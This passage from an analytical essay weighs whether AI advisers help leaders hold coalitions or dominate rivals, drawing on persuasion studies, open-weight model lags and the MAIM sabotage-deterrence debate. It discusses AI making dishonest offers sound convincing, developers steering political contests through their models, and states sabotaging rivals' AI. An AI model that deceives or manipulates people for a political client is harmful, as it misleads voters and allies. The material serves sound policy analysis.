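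The advantage came largely from speed and volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Speed should matter less in negotiations between governments or parties, which have staff to prepare their arguments and weeks to consider the other side's.

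The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did, but it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A temporary effect may be enough for an election campaign if it lasts until polling day, but a coalition has to survive for years while rivals make counter-offers.

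Coalition partners also have more at stake than participants in a paid experiment, who lose nothing if a wrong argument changes their minds about a policy. A party that joins the wrong government may lose its voters. Partners can check the leader's claims with their own experts and compare the promises each of them has received. The experiments paired strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they tested.

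Partial success can also be worth less in keeping partners than in persuading voters. A campaign that persuades 10 voters out of 100 gets 10 votes, but a leader who needs three partners may get nothing from keeping two. If each partner is 95% likely to stay in any given year, the leader has only a 46% chance of keeping all three for five years. An adviser who raised the yearly figure to 98% would increase the five-year chance to 74%.

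Breaking up an opposing coalition is easier than keeping one together, because the leader often has to persuade only one member. If each of three rivals has an independent 10% chance of accepting an offer, the chance that at least one accepts is about 27%. Persuasive machines may therefore do more to divide coalitions than to preserve them. That would help a leader who faces a fragile alliance, but it would also help the opposition if the leader depends on partners.

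### Why partners might stop listening

Even excellent advice can't make a promise binding. In the example of players with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, better arguments would not remove the strongest player's incentive to expel its partners later.

A reputation for clever persuasion can make it harder for a leader to convince other parties that an offer is honest. Suppose a party thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader's offer is honest. If honest offers sound convincing 90% of the time and dishonest ones only 30%, a convincing offer should raise that probability to 75%. But if the party believes the leader has an adviser who can make dishonest offers sound just as convincing as honest ones, the probability stays at 50%. A cautious party will then ask for concessions in advance, or for control of a ministry that the leader can't easily take back, and either one reduces what the leader can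 keep.

People do not always become this cautious. Hackenburg and colleagues report that earlier research has not found that labeling messages as AI-written makes them less persuasive. In their own experiments, participants could hardly tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims. A leader may therefore be able to mislead voters for a long time, even if they know the leader uses AI.

Allies can judge a leader more easily by what it delivers than by trying to detect its lies. The king of Chu did not need to be good at detecting lies to notice that Qin had kept the land it promised him. A good adviser would foresee how allies react to broken promises and might tell the leader to keep most of its promises. This could make the leader more successful in the long run, but it would also have to share more of the gains and leave its partners strong enough to resist later.

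### When rivals have similar advice

A leader's rivals can use AI as well, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap on Epoch's general index of ability was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. These estimates don't measure skill at negotiation, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

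To make 20 gains in the four months before its rivals caught up with its first adviser, a leader would need one about every six days, but elections and treaties take much longer. At two important contests a year, 20 gains would take a decade. The leader could stay four months ahead by repeatedly replacing its adviser with a newer one, but nobody knows whether that lead would decide many contests. The finding that smaller models play Diplomacy adequately gives some reason to doubt it.

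An actor who lost exclusive access to machine advice early would lose most of its benefit. Suppose a leader's AI adviser lowers the risk that each gain provokes an effective counter-coalition from 5% to 1%, but only for the first five of 20 gains. After that, rivals get similar advice and the risk returns to 5%. The leader's chance of making all 20 gains is then 44%, compared with 36% without an adviser and 82% if the advantage had lasted.

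Rivals can often pay for the same closed model that the leader uses, so they may not need an open-weight one. A lasting advantage would therefore require a developer to withhold its best model from rivals or make it work less well for them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that developers could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Developers could then gain power even if all their customers had equal access. A developer, or a government that controls one, is thus more likely to keep an exclusive advantage than a politician who buys a subscription.

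Machine advice could change the contest even if the actor and its rivals had equally good advice. It should help the rivals most when they fail to unite because of a mistake. An adviser could combine records from several fields to show that one actor keeps winning, or work out a division of ministries that gives no coalition member a strong reason to leave. It could also help when each rival would join a coalition if it expected enough others to join.

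Advice would help rivals much less when they have good reasons not to cooperate. In a volunteer's dilemma, a competent adviser might tell its client to leave the burden to somebody else. Another might advise that its client would gain more by joining the leader. A coalition of six parties also has to reconcile six sets of recommendations, while a leader can act on advice alone. Equal access to advice would therefore reduce the leader's advantage most where rivals already share an interest in stopping it and only lack information or a plan.

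### Sabotaging a bid for dominance

States that can't match a rival's AI might try to disrupt it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten sabotage if a rival seems close to developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They compare a state that alone has such AI to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out the local allies who supplied most of Cortés's army, but it explains why other states would not want to wait until the leader had started winning.

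Attacking a rival's computer systems or data centres would be a form of balancing, but it might not need a coalition, because a single capable state could do it. That state would face a volunteer's dilemma in which one volunteer may be enough, and its willingness to act would depend heavily on the danger of retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat of an attack can deter even if nobody could prove who had carried it out. Secrecy would also make volunteering safer, as it did for voters in an Athenian ostracism.

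In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no unmistakable event, like a missile launch, that states would know they had to respond to. A leader could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. They also doubt that rivals would see the danger clearly or that an attack would do lasting damage, since the leader could rebuild its data centres or move its work elsewhere. A rival might accept the risk of domination rather than risk nuclear retaliation for an attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, likewise argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit.

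Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could respond to one especially dangerous activity, AI research that machines carry out without human involvement. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that large data centres are hard to hide, and that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. They note that no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response.

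Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also objected that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its AI programme, since stopping would lose it roughly what sabotage would. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection, and that ignoring repeated warnings would show others how hostile it was. This is a weaker result than deterrence, but the warning could help rivals unite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI systems and the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States could deter conflict without disrupting its own technological progress.

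Sabotage would be much less useful against a political leader who is winning with the help of an existing model. Training an advanced model takes enormous data centres, but advising one leader takes only a little computing power, which could be located almost anywhere. The leader would not have to automate AI research or do anything else that rivals had declared unacceptable. Destroying the model might also achieve little if the leader could download another the same day.
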